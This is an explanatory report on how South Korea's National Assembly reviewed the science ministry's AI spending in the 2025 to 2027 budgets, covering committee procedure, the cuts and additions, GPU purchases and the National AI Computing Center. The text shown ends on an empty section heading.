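# How South Korea's National Assembly Science and ICT Committee Reviewed AI Spending in the 2025 and 2026 Budgets

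## How the committee reviews the science ministry's budget

The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee is a standing committee of the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber legislature. It oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT, which funds much of the public AI programme, including computing capacity, research grants, training for engineers, and help for Korean companies that build their own AI models. Every November the committee reviews the ministry's budget for the coming year and votes on changes. Its review is preliminary, and the Special Committee on Budget and Accounts (the Budget Committee), which reviews the whole state budget, can overrule much of what it decides. The law also makes it harder for legislators to add money than to cut it.

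The Science and ICT Committee covers the science ministry, the broadcasting regulator, the nuclear safety regulator and the space agency. *2025년도 예산안 심의결과* (이, 한 and colleagues, 2024), the National Assembly Budget Office's record of the 2025 budget review, puts the four bodies' combined 2025 spending at 20.1 trillion won. The ministry accounts for nearly 19 trillion won of that (about $13 billion).

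Two parties dominate the Assembly, the Democratic Party and the People Power Party. The Democratic Party held a majority of the 300 seats during both the 2025 and 2026 budget reviews. When the Science and ICT Committee was formed in June 2024, its 20 members included eleven Democrats, seven members of the People Power Party and two from smaller parties. The Democrats kept their committee majority through both reviews, and one of them, Choi Min-hee, was chair throughout. The presidency changed parties between the reviews. The Constitutional Court removed the People Power Party's Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025, and the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung won the election in June. The Democrats therefore reviewed an opponent's budget in November 2024 and their own government's a year later, when the ministers whose agreement they needed for any increase were from their own side.

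### From the government bill to the plenary vote

South Korea's fiscal year is the calendar year. The State Finance Act requires the government to submit its budget bill to the Assembly at least 120 days before the year begins, or by early September. Article 54 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* sets a looser limit of 90 days. The bill comes with an explanation of each project and a performance plan. The government submitted the 2025 bill on 2 September 2024, and it went to the standing committees the next day. The committees began their reviews two months later, after the government's budget speech on 4 November.

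The Science and ICT Committee began reviewing its part of the budget on 11 November. The committee's expert staff, who are permanent Assembly officials and not party appointees, present a written review report. They check, among other things, whether the ministry spent last year's money, whether a new project is ready to start and whether another ministry already does the same work. They have no vote, but their report gives members of every party the same list of weak points. The budget subcommittee then met on 13, 14 and 19 November to settle the changes, and the full committee voted on 20 November.

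That vote produces the preliminary review report, which lists every increase and cut. The report also includes written opinions on how ministries should spend the money; the committee attached 48 for the 2025 budget. The budget can go ahead without such a report. In 2024, the standing committees for finance and education never reached a vote, but the Budget Committee still handled their ministries' budgets.

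The Budget Committee starts its review before the standing committees finish theirs. In 2024 it held a public hearing on 31 October, took up the bill on 7 November, heard its own expert staff's report and questioned ministers until 14 November. Its small adjustment subcommittee negotiates the details, working from the preliminary reviews and usually considering cuts first. 이 and colleagues record that the subcommittee first met on 18 November, two days before the Science and ICT Committee voted, and held ten sittings by 29 November. Asia Business Daily's *Budget and Tax Law Discussions Decided by Negotiation 'Closed-Door'*, a report on an earlier budget, described how the rival parties' leaders then settled the outcome in private. This is the hardest part of the review for outsiders to follow because few written records explain why the final budget differs from what the Science and ICT Committee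 sought in its preliminary report.

The Budget Committee must produce a review report with an amended bill by 30 November. If it misses that date, the government's unamended bill normally goes to the plenary, the sitting of the whole Assembly, under a rule in force since 2014. This gives the government some protection against delay. In 2024 the Budget Committee finished on 29 November, meeting the deadline for the first time since the rule began.

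The plenary can still change the text before it passes the final budget. In December 2024 it adopted an amendment from 169 members, led by Park Chan-dae of the Democratic Party, that rearranged the tax revenue estimates but left the Budget Committee's spending figures unchanged. Article 54 requires the plenary to vote by 2 December, 30 days before the new year. There is no penalty for lateness, and the vote on the 2025 budget came on 10 December. If the year begins without a budget, the government may keep its agencies running, meet its legal obligations and continue projects that the Assembly has already approved, but a new AI project would have to wait until the budget passes.

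The government may also propose a supplementary budget during the year, and it goes through much the same process. Jeong's *Assembly committee approves $9.75B supplementary budget for consumption initiative* reports that a standing committee passed one in July 2025 over an opposition member's objection to the extra debt, and that it then went to the Budget Committee for final review.

### Why a cut is easier than an increase

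Under Article 57 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, the Assembly needs the government's consent to increase a spending item or create a new one. It can cut spending without consent. For the 2025 and 2026 budgets, the Ministry of Economy and Finance decided whether to give consent.

A standing committee can vote for any increase in November and include it in its preliminary report without the government's consent, which matters only at the end of the process. In November 2023, when the People Power Party was in government, its floor leader Yoon Jae-ok cited Article 57 in criticizing the Democratic Party for pushing increases through several standing committees on its own, according to Asia Business Daily. His examples included 705.3 billion won for local shopping vouchers, and he also mentioned the Science and ICT Committee's increase for research and development. The complaint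 was legally weak because a preliminary vote doesn't authorize spending, but it made more sense politically because such votes leave the government to refuse popular projects one by one.

The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, criticised the finance ministry for not using its power of consent to restrain the Assembly, Asia Business Daily reported in November 2024. The auditor wanted a proper procedure for increases, with the supporting documents kept on file. It said projects in the districts of powerful members had often become part of the compromise. This suggests that the finance ministry agrees to some increases and expects the Assembly to leave other parts of the bill alone in return.

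Article 84 of the National Assembly Act requires the Budget Committee to respect the standing committees' preliminary reviews. The Budget Committee needs a standing committee's consent to restore money that committee has cut. It also needs consent to create a new item, but the standing committee is taken to agree if it doesn't respond within 72 hours. The Budget Committee doesn't need consent to drop an increase, or even to cut a project that the standing committee wanted to enlarge. For 2025, the Science and ICT Committee voted to add 14 billion won to the ministry's funding for the National Research Council of Science and Technology, which oversees government research institutes. The final budget instead cut that funding by 31.25 billion won, on the ground that choosing new research teams would take up the first three months of the year.

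To illustrate both rules, suppose the government bill has 100 billion won for an AI project, and the Science and ICT Committee either cuts 20 billion won or adds 20 billion won.

| Stage (invented figures, billion won) | The committee cuts 20 | The committee adds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bill | 100 | 100 |
| Science and ICT Committee's vote | 80 | 120 |
| Budget Committee | 80, or up to 100 if the Science and ICT Committee consents | 120 if the government consents, otherwise 100 |
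| Plenary vote | 80 | 120 or 100 |

Both committees and the plenary can pass the cut without the government's consent, and the Budget Committee may cut the project below 80 billion. If the Budget Committee restores the money instead, it needs the Science and ICT Committee's consent but not the government's, since 100 billion is no more than the government proposed. The added 20 billion needs the adjustment subcommittee's approval and then the government's consent, and the government may agree to only part of it. If the talks fail, the project goes back to 100 billion.

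For 2025, the government proposed 34.47 billion won for a project to spread the use of AI in everyday life. The Science and ICT Committee voted to add 40 billion to some parts of the project and cut 3.6 billion from others, which would have raised the total to 70.87 billion. The Assembly then passed a budget that kept cuts but dropped every proposed increase, leaving the project with 30.87 billion. The committee also voted to give 1.5 billion won to a plan to find and train children gifted in AI, which was not in the government bill, but the plan received no money in the final budget.

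A few of the committee's cuts were also dropped that year. It had cut 250 million won from a ministry project on streaming services to give the same sum to the broadcasting regulator. 이 and colleagues explain that the Budget Committee never reached the review of increases, so the regulator's increase lapsed and the ministry kept its money. Anyone tracing a single project therefore has to check whether a cut was meant to fund an increase elsewhere.

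### How to read the figures

Reports on the ministry's budget often give different totals for the same year, and usually each is correct. When the 2025 budget passed, the ministry put its share at 18.9 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily. In September 2026, *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표* (김, 2026) gave the ministry's 2025 total as 21 trillion won. The smaller figure is the base budget the Assembly passed in December 2024. The larger one almost certainly includes the 2025 supplementary budgets, because the article lists it beside a 2026 total of 23.8 trillion won that includes supplementary money. The article compares the 2027 bill with the 2026 supplementary budget, and the arithmetic matches that total.

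The size of the increase depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison. The ministry's 23.8 trillion won for 2026 is a rise of about 13% from 21 trillion won, but about 26% from 18.9 trillion. Similarly, the government's 2026 bill for the whole state budget, at 728 trillion won, was 8.1% above the 2025 base budget but only 3.5% above 2025 spending after two supplementary budgets. Comparisons between years should use either base budgets for both or totals after supplementary budgets for both.

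Smaller gaps between figures come from bookkeeping. 이 and colleagues give the ministry's final 2025 spending as 18.94 trillion won in one table and 18.81 trillion in another. The difference of 128 billion matches the part of the Nuclear Energy Fund that pays for nuclear safety. The ministry's own figure of 18.9 trillion combines 16.93 trillion from the ordinary budget with 1.97 trillion from funds, which are public accounts outside it, so an article that quotes only the "budget" leaves out about a tenth of the money. Lists of individual projects can also mislead, because they include transfers between government accounts. The largest cut listed for the ministry in 2025, 259.8 billion won, reduced a deposit from the postal service's account into another state fund and took no money from any programme. The ministry's total spending fell only 76.2 billion won below the government's bill.

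The government's figure of 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 bill covers all ministries, while the 9.42 trillion won that 김 reports for 2027 covers only the Ministry of Science and ICT, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2027 bill would raise the ministry's AI budget from about 5.1 trillion won to 9.42 trillion. That is 57% of the government-wide total, which puts AI spending across all ministries at roughly 16.5 trillion won. The 2027 figures date from September 2026 and show the cabinet's proposal before any changes by the Assembly.

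The ministry's budget categories also change from year to year. For 2025 it advertised 870 billion won for "AI and digital innovation", according to Asia Business Daily. That category included digital projects with little connection to AI and left out AI chips, which the ministry counted under a separate research heading of 4.3 trillion won. The difference between the 870 billion won and the 5.1 trillion won for 2026 therefore doesn't measure growth in AI spending. Individual projects are safer to compare across years than headline categories, provided that a project has kept its name and contents.

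## What the parties cut, added and traded in each budget

The Science and ICT Committee voted to add more than a trillion won each time it reviewed the 2025 and 2026 budgets. Both times, the Assembly then passed a smaller state budget than the government had proposed. The Assembly increased the 2027 budget, but the Ministry of Science and ICT got almost none of the increase.

The table gives the main totals in trillion won. The committee's column shows its net change to the bill, and a dash marks a total that the committee doesn't review as a whole.

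| Budget | Government bill | Science and ICT Committee | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole state budget | 677.4 | – | 673.3 |
| 2025, science ministry | 18.97 | +1.68 | 18.90 |
| 2025, AI in all ministries | | – | about 3.3 |
| 2026, whole state budget | 728.0 | – | 727.9 |
| 2026, all bodies under the committee | | +1.33 (interim) | |
| 2026, AI in all ministries | 10.1 | – | 9.9 |
| 2027, whole state budget | 820.9 | – | 825.0 |
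| 2027, science ministry | 29.65 | | 29.73 |
| 2027, AI in the science ministry | 9.42 | | 9.4 |

### The cuts-only budget for 2025

The Yoon government's 2025 budget bill proposed 5.9% more for the ministry than in 2024. The ministry's research budget rose by about 16%, after scientists criticised cuts the year before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Ministry of Science and ICT Budget*. That report also lists 370 billion won for a new cloud project using AI chips, but this is probably a translation error, since the official record lists 37 billion.

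On 20 November 2024 the Science and ICT Committee voted to add 1.73 trillion won to the ministry's budget and cut 54.6 billion. Much of the increase was for AI, and often for "AX", the Korean shorthand for AI transformation, which means bringing AI into existing industries. The largest AI increases in the list that 이 and colleagues compiled were:

| Project (billion won) | Government bill | Committee's increase | Final budget |
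|---|---|---|---|
| AX for regional manufacturing | 0 | 450.0 | 0 |
| Computing for AI research | 9.0 | 321.7 | 9.0 |
| AX demonstration valley | 0 | 95.7 | 0 |
| AI in everyday life | 34.5 | 40.0 | 30.9 |
| AI in the media industry | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| AX for regional industry | 0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Promising new AI technologies | 6.3 | 18.1 | 6.3 |

The first three projects account for half of what the committee added to the ministry's budget. They total 867 billion won, almost exactly what the ministry later advertised as its whole 2025 programme for "AI and digital innovation". None of the increases in the table made it into the final budget.

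The Budget Committee, where the Democratic Party also had a majority, dropped the AI increases. The Democrats could not have kept them without the government's consent, and talks with the government over increases had failed. On 29 November, the Democrats passed a budget through the committee that cut 4.1 trillion won from 284 projects and increased funding for none. They had backed the AI increases in the Science and ICT Committee nine days earlier.

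President Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December and named the opposition's budget cuts among his reasons. The Assembly voted within hours to end it. On 10 December, the plenary passed the cuts-only budget.

The People Power Party blamed the Democrats for the damage to AI. In January 2025 Ahn Cheol-soo, chair of the party's special committee on AI, said that the Democratic-led cuts had left no money to buy NPUs, chips specialised for AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Kukim AI Special Committee "Securing Future Food Sources"* reported his remarks.

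The official record only partly supports Ahn. The Assembly cut only two of the science ministry's projects with AI in their names, the everyday AI project and the cloud project, which lost 0.4 billion won. The Science and ICT Committee had already voted for both cuts. Computing for AI research kept the full 9 billion in the government's bill. The Assembly dropped the extra 321.7 billion, which the government had not proposed. Ahn had a stronger case about the lost opportunity, because the Democrats chose to pass a budget with no increases.

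The Democrats defended their cuts in general by saying they had targeted reserves and poorly documented expense accounts. The figures support this for the budget as a whole. The general reserve lost 2.4 trillion won, or 58% of the total cut, and interest on government bonds lost another 500 billion. The Assembly also removed 40 billion won in investigation expenses from the Ministry of Justice, saying the ministry had not properly documented their use. The science ministry lost 76.2 billion, less than 2% of the total cut. On AI, the party's main response was to ask for more money.

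### The supplementary budget of spring 2025

The Assembly attached 36 opinions to the 2025 budget. In the first, it told the government not to use transfers between accounts or the reserve to restore funding the Assembly had cut. If a project needed more money, the government was to request it in a supplementary budget. 이 and colleagues explain that the opinion was meant to protect the Assembly's power over the budget. It also gave both parties a reason to reopen the budget early in the year.

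Both parties had a political reason to add AI spending. The People Power Party could say it was repairing the Democrats' cuts, and the Democrats could show that they had opposed Yoon's spending, not investment in technology. In late January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which made Korea's shortage of computing power a more urgent issue for both parties.

They disagreed over how much to spend and what to buy. Ahn wanted talks to start as soon as possible on a supplementary budget that included money for NPUs. The Democratic Party's Jeong Dong-young proposed trillions of won in support for buying GPUs, The Asia Business Daily reported, and Ahn replied that a purchase on that scale needed careful thought. In February the Democrats proposed a supplementary budget of about 35 trillion won, including some 13 trillion for consumption coupons. The People Power Party objected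 to the coupons much more than to the AI money.

The government's own proposal in April was far smaller, at 12.2 trillion won, with about 1.8 trillion for AI, mostly to buy GPUs. The Assembly passed a 13.8 trillion won version on 1 May. The Democrats got 400 billion won for local shopping vouchers, which the government had left out, but did not get their coupon programme. Both parties could support the AI spending, so it was one of the easier parts to agree on.

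A second supplementary budget followed in July, under President Lee. By 김's figures, the two supplementary budgets together added roughly 2.1 trillion won to the ministry's 2025 total. That is more than the net increase of 1.68 trillion won the committee had sought in November, but it didn't restore the items on the committee's list. Most of the new AI money went to GPUs, whereas the largest item on the list had been the regional manufacturing project.

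### The 2026 budget and the dispute over AI labels

The Lee government's first full budget bill put AI spending across all ministries at 10.1 trillion won. The increase reported in MLex's *South Korea's 2026 budget sets 206 percent rise in funding for AI projects* implies about 3.3 trillion won for 2025. Some of that growth may have come from ministries labeling more of their work as AI, and this became the main argument over AI in the Budget Committee.

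The Science and ICT Committee wanted to spend still more, and by 18 November 2025 it had voted for a net increase of 1.333 trillion won, according to an interim count in The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Budget Increases by 12 Trillion Won* (2025). That was the fourth-largest increase among the twelve committees in the count. The figure covers all the bodies the committee oversees and doesn't separate AI from other spending, so it can't be compared with the government-wide AI total.

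At about the same time, the Budget Committee's adjustment subcommittee kept finding AI projects in different ministries' budgets. During its review of the science ministry, Cho Jeong-hun of the People Power Party asked the finance ministry to add up all AI and AX spending by ministry so members could look for overlap. He worried less about the total than about splitting it up, which he said could leave the government running dozens of separate funds. His party colleague Choi Hyung-doo asked what had become of the money for training AI workers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

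Members put one AI project after another on hold. Noh Jong-myeon of the Democratic Party suggested reviewing them together once the figures were ready. Han Byung-do, the Democrat who chaired the Budget Committee, then ordered the finance ministry to submit a breakdown by ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over "Everyone Allocating AI Budgets"* reported the exchange. Han defended the spending, comparing it with South Korea's early investment in the internet, which many people had also thought foolish.

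The finance ministry replied that it had already checked for "AI washing", in which a ministry presents an old project as new by adding the AI label. It said KISTEP, a state institute that evaluates research, had helped it remove such projects and sort out overlaps before the bill reached the Assembly. This was a reasonable first check, but the government was judging its own bill. Cho's request would have let legislators compare the projects themselves.

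On 2 December 2025, party leaders Kim Byung-kee of the Democrats and Song Eon-seok of the People Power Party settled the budget, agreeing to cut about 4.3 trillion won and keep all increases within that amount. The cuts covered AI support, policy funds and the reserve, according to Financial News' *Ruling and Opposition Parties Reach Swift Agreement on Budget Bill* (2025). The leaders raised spending on one AI project, a demonstration of AI in transport, as well as on power grids, scholarships, veterans' allowances and a recovery system for the state data center that burned in September.

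In the deal, the Democrats protected the government's main programmes, including local shopping vouchers and the National Growth Fund, which is part of a plan to put 150 trillion won into AI, chips, biotechnology and other advanced industries over five years. In return, the People Power Party got a budget no larger than the government's bill. Song called the deal a broad compromise for the sake of people's livelihoods, but complained that the majority had pushed ahead without respect for the minority (Hwang, 2025, *South Korea's rival parties agree to pass 2026 fiscal budget*).

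Hwang counts 9.3 trillion won in cuts and 9.2 trillion in additions, each more than twice the 4.3 trillion in the agreement. The agreement left out money that moved between ministries in a government reorganisation, which probably explains most of the gap.

The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Agree to Process Next Year's Budget Bill* (2025) reported that the leaders did not publish how much of the cut fell on AI support. The best available measure is the government-wide AI total, which fell from 10.1 trillion won in the bill to 9.9 trillion in the final budget, a figure from the science ministry's December briefing that MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) summarised. The net cut was about 200 billion won, or 2%. The gross cut was probably larger, because some AI projects gained money.

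These figures don't show which ministries' budgets were cut, or whether the cut came from Han's review of overlapping projects. The Science and ICT Committee can't be credited with it, because the party leaders made the deal and the committee had voted for more spending. Much of what the committee wanted was probably left out. By 18 November the standing committees had asked for a net increase of 11.9 trillion won, with two of the biggest-spending committees yet to finish, and the leaders left room for 4.3 trillion.

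### The 2027 budget and the future response fund

In the 2027 bill, the parties fought mainly over the future response fund, a new state fund for the extra tax revenue from a boom in South Korea's chip industry, rather than over the steep rise in the science ministry's AI spending. The bill gave the fund an income of 162.3 trillion won and set its 2027 spending at 45.4 trillion. *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은* (김, 2026) lists AI and advanced industry, young people, the regions and training among the fund's purposes.

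Park Hong-keun, the minister of planning and budget, argued that the state should not use up the windfall in a single year. *박홍근 "반도체 호황 재원, 청년·성장동력에 투자"* (손, 2026) reported that he wanted to invest it in future growth and in young people. The People Power Party saw the bill as a way to bypass the Assembly, since it would let the government change the fund's main spending items by up to 30% without a vote.

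Members of both parties shared that worry at first. In August 2026, Democratic members of the Budget Committee supported the fund's purpose but asked the government to respect the Assembly's right to review it. People Power Party members criticized it more harshly, warning of "pocket money" for the government and a permanent supplementary budget, according to 박 (2026), in *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 "국회 통제 필요"*.

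In November, the Democrats passed the finance committee's part of the budget on their own. The People Power Party's members on that committee demanded a halt to the review of the fund until the Assembly had settled the law behind it, as 조 (2026) reported in *국힘 재경위 "與, 날치기 예산 통과⋯미래기금 심사 중단해야"*. Their protest concerned the finance committee, not the Science and ICT Committee.

The Budget Committee's adjustment subcommittee put off the fund until 26 November, six days before the deadline. Na Kyung-won of the People Power Party wanted to scrap it and put the money into the ordinary budget. Song Eon-seok said the fund would weaken the rule that surplus revenue goes first to repaying debt, and could reduce the tax money local governments receive. He also cited National Assembly Budget Office figures showing no surplus revenue from 2029, and called it reckless to make so much spending depend on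 one industry. *여야, 예산안 처리 시한 엿새 앞두고 여전히 미래대응기금 공방* (박, 2026) gives their arguments.

Song's point about revenue is the hardest to answer, because AI programmes started with windfall money will still need funding when the windfall ends. The Democrats' strongest argument for the fund was about timing, since saving part of a good year's revenue makes more sense than spending it all at once. Repaying debt would also have avoided spending it all on programmes that year.

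The floor leaders, Han Byung-do of the Democrats and Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party, reached a deal on 2 December 2026. Han had ordered the AI breakdown a year earlier. They kept the fund but lowered the share that the government could change without a vote from 30% to 20%, and they agreed to let the fund use spare money to repay government bonds (조, 2026, *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나*). They also cut the fund's planned spending for 2027 to 39 trillion won. If the government changed the full 20% of every item, it could now move about 7.8 trillion won, compared with 13.6 trillion under the bill.

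The plenary passed the budget that evening by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, reports 6.2 trillion won in cuts and 10.3 trillion in increases. It was the first budget in five years to grow in the Assembly. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, reports that the government will pay for the net increase of 4.1 trillion won from the new fund's reserves. The People Power Party had objected to the fund for months before the final deal.

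The science ministry received only a small part of the increase. Its total budget rose 81.5 billion won (0.3%) above the bill to 29.73 trillion, while its AI spending stayed at 9.4 trillion, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. Because the AI figure is rounded, the actual amount may have changed by several tens of billions of won. The ministry announced the 81.5 billion as a net change and did not name the committee that had added it. Research spending across all ministries fell about 75 billion won below the bill to 39.4 trillion, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

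The fund supplies 8.3 trillion won, equal to 28% of the ministry's 2027 budget, for new growth industries and for training top scientists and AI specialists. If the surplus revenue runs out in 2029, the government will have to find that money elsewhere, draw down the fund's reserves or shrink the programmes.

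## Money for the computing center and GPUs

To get computing power for AI, the government planned to take a share in a joint company that would build the National AI Computing Center. It also bought GPUs and placed them in cloud companies' data centers to cover the years before the center opened. By June 2026, the ministry had chosen hosts for about 23,000 GPUs, but construction of the center had not started.

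### The National AI Computing Center

The Science and ICT Committee questions the ministry in an annual audit shortly before reviewing its budget. At the audit on 25 October 2024, Lee Jung-heon of the Democratic Party asked the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, whether AI infrastructure needed bold investment. The government had announced a center costing up to 2 trillion won as part of a plan to increase the country's AI computing capacity fifteenfold by 2030. "Personally, I think 2030 is too slow," Yoo replied, and he said investment should begin within two years. The Asia Business Daily's *Regarding AI support budget cuts, "We will look into it"* reported the exchange.

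Lee also complained that the ministry was spending less on a project that provided computing to companies that couldn't afford their own. The project's budget had risen from 19.7 billion won in 2020 to 32.5 billion in 2022, then dropped to 13.2 billion in 2024. Yoo promised to look into it. The 2025 base budget gave the project 19.8 billion, and the government's supplementary proposal the next spring would have brought it to 34.5 billion.

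By February 2025 the planned investment in the center had grown to as much as 2.5 trillion won. Yoo wanted the country to have about 15,000 GPUs in 2025 and 30,000 by the end of 2026 or early 2027, rather than by 2030. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Securing 15,000 GPUs Within This Year"* reports that he argued this only brought forward money the state already meant to spend.

Under the original terms, public bodies would own 51% of the joint company and private partners 49%, and loans from state-run banks would help pay for the building and equipment. In 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), a joint plan that several ministries issued in April, the government expected to finish its financial review of the bidders by August, set up the company by October and open the center by 2027.

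No company bid for the computing center by the May 2025 deadline, and a second tender in June also failed. The terms gave private partners a minority of the shares but could require them to buy out the state's stake later. The partners also had to use some Korean AI chips, which the government wanted to supply up to half of the center's computing by 2030. On 18 June the ministry told the new president's policy planning committee that it would rethink the project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Reports to National Policy Planning Committee*.

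The ministry tried again in September with easier terms. It cut the public share from a majority to below 30%, dropped the buyout clause and removed the quota for Korean chips, which had been its strongest means of making the center buy them. The new terms required the center to have at least 15,000 advanced GPUs by 2028. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, made the only bid in October and became the state's partner. It proposed a site at Solaseado, a development zone in Haenam on the southwest coast.

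Bae Kyung-hoon, who succeeded Yoo as science minister, said on 29 May 2026 that construction of the center would begin in the second half of the year. The Asia Business Daily ran the news under the headline *Construction Begins on National AI Computing Center, Infrastructure Expansion Underway*, although Bae was describing a plan. The April 2025 timetable had set the start of work for November 2025. The investment Yoo wanted within two years of the audit therefore came more from GPU purchases than from the center.

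### What 1.46 trillion won bought in 2025

The 2025 base budget had no money for buying GPUs on the scale the government proposed that spring. The supplementary budget created a new item for AI computing, for which the government asked for 1.62 trillion won, or 88% of all the AI money in its proposal. About 1.46 trillion won of this was for buying 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of the year, and most of the rest was for renting others in the meantime. The item was about five times the 321.7 billion won that the Science and ICT Committee had tried to add for AI research computing the previous November.

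The ministry chose cloud companies as hosts because their data centers already had room for the GPUs. Each company would buy and install the GPUs with state funds, while the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, a public body under the ministry, would own them. The April plan left open the possibility of moving them to the National AI Computing Center later.

In July 2025, after a month of bidding, proposal reviews and site inspections, the ministry announced that it had chosen Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives the number of chips at each company. The B200 and the older H200 are both Nvidia GPUs.

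| Host | GPU model | Total | For the state | For the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | B200 | 7,656 | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Naver Cloud | H200 | 3,056 | 2,296 | 760 |
| Kakao | B200 | 2,424 | 2,040 | 384 |
| All three | | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |

The ministry planned for 10,000 GPUs and got 13,000. The state can use 10,456 of them, about 5% more than planned, and the hosts keep the other fifth for their own operations.

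The average cost per chip also depends on which chips are counted. Dividing 1.46 trillion won by all 13,136 chips gives about 111 million won, while dividing by only the 10,456 for the state gives about 140 million won, or roughly $100,000. The second figure is better for judging what the public got for its money.

Both figures cover more than the GPUs themselves. The money bought complete servers, which hold eight GPUs each in the state's B200 clusters, and the software and systems that let many users share them. NHN's machines also have water cooling. The hosts provided the data center space, and the GPUs they keep are probably part of their payment for housing and running the rest. If so, the state is paying for some of the electricity and staff with GPUs instead of cash, and that cost doesn't appear as a separate item in the budget.

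### Who gets to use them

Universities, research institutes and companies apply for GPUs through a single website, and the ministry decides based on their proposals and its own priorities. Under a plan approved in December 2025, about 4,000 GPUs went to industry and research, 3,000 to projects run by government ministries, and 3,000 to the teams building Korean foundation models. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026) gives the total as 13,000, but the three shares add up to 10,000. The hosts' own GPUs account for most of the difference.

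Twenty-eight ministries and other government agencies submitted 121 projects, more than their share of the GPUs could support. At the end of March 2026, the government chose 52 projects, which received a total of 2,832 GPUs. The law firm Shin & Kim described the largest projects in *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026). A self-driving car project received 304 B200s, a set of AI models for particular industries received 256, the weather agency received 128 for forecasting, and a project on Arctic shipping routes received 64.

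The ministry planned to hand out these GPUs as each project became ready, starting in April, about nine months after it had announced the hosts. The delay made idle GPUs a concern, since they lose value as newer models appear, whether or not anyone uses them. The ministry responded by lending unused GPUs to companies and researchers for short periods while late projects prepared. It also checks usage every month and can take GPUs back from a project that falls short of its plan or uses them for something else. There were more than twice as many applications as places, so idle GPUs are more likely to result from slow starts than from a lack of demand.

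### The 2026 purchase and the moving targets

In March 2026 the ministry opened a tender worth about 2 trillion won, this time allowing foreign companies to compete (최, 2026, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*). Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, all Korean companies, won in June. They are to provide 10,000 GPUs, including some of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). Naver is now a host for the second time, and Samsung SDS now has a part in both the GPU purchases and the computing center.

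The Science and ICT Committee's influence on this purchase is hard to establish because the interim count of its changes to the 2026 bill has no separate figure for GPUs. The 2 trillion won tender shows that the GPU programme kept most of its money despite that year's cuts to AI support.

President Lee still thought the GPU purchases were too slow. On 26 June 2026 he hinted that a supplementary budget, if there was one, could pay for more GPUs, according to 이데일리's *李대통령 “GPU 확충 속도 느리다”…추경 통한 추가확보 시사* (2026).

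The targets have been harder to follow than the purchases. According to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025), Bae told the committee's audit on 13 October 2025 that the government would reach 50,000 GPUs by 2028, ahead of schedule, and that the public and private sectors together would reach 200,000 by 2030. By May 2026 he was promising 260,000 by 2030. Yet the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, set the deadline for the first 50,000 at the end of 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[AI Powerhouse Dream, Interim Report Card]①AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive*. The later date may be the formal deadline and 2028 the ministry's own goal.

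The 2025 and 2026 purchases, plus the 10,000 GPUs planned for 2027, come to about 33,000. The center's first 15,000 would bring the total to 48,000, which makes the target of about 50,000 by 2028 plausible if the center opens on time. If it doesn't, the ministry would need about 17,000 more from elsewhere, and buying them would cost about 6.5 trillion won at the price in the 2027 bill. A state supercomputer with 8,500 advanced GPUs, which the government planned to open in the first half of 2026, would halve that gap if the ministry counts it toward the target.

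### Buying or renting

Renting GPUs is quicker than buying them, and the ministry always treated the two as compatible. In April 2025 it proposed spending 172.3 billion won to rent about 2,600 GPUs that Korean companies already had. About 2,000 were for the foundation model teams, who would move to state-owned GPUs in 2026.

Renting those 2,000 GPUs just to bridge that gap would cost 157.6 billion won, or about 79 million won each. Renting a GPU twice at that price would cost more than the 140 million won the state paid for each GPU it bought. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for buying. Although half of the rented GPUs were to be H100s, an older model, a rental price normally includes electricity and maintenance, and the state bears the loss when a chip it owns goes out of date. Buying was still probably cheaper for users who need GPUs continuously for two years or more.

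The ministry still rents GPUs when it wants a service running quickly. Its 2027 budget bill includes 250 billion won for "AI for All", a free chatbot and set of AI agents for the public. Ministry official Gong Jin-ho said the money could rent about 2,000 B200s, enough for ten million users a day, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. If the whole sum went on rent, each GPU would cost 125 million won for the year, close to what the state paid to buy one in 2025.

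### Nvidia and the Korean alternatives

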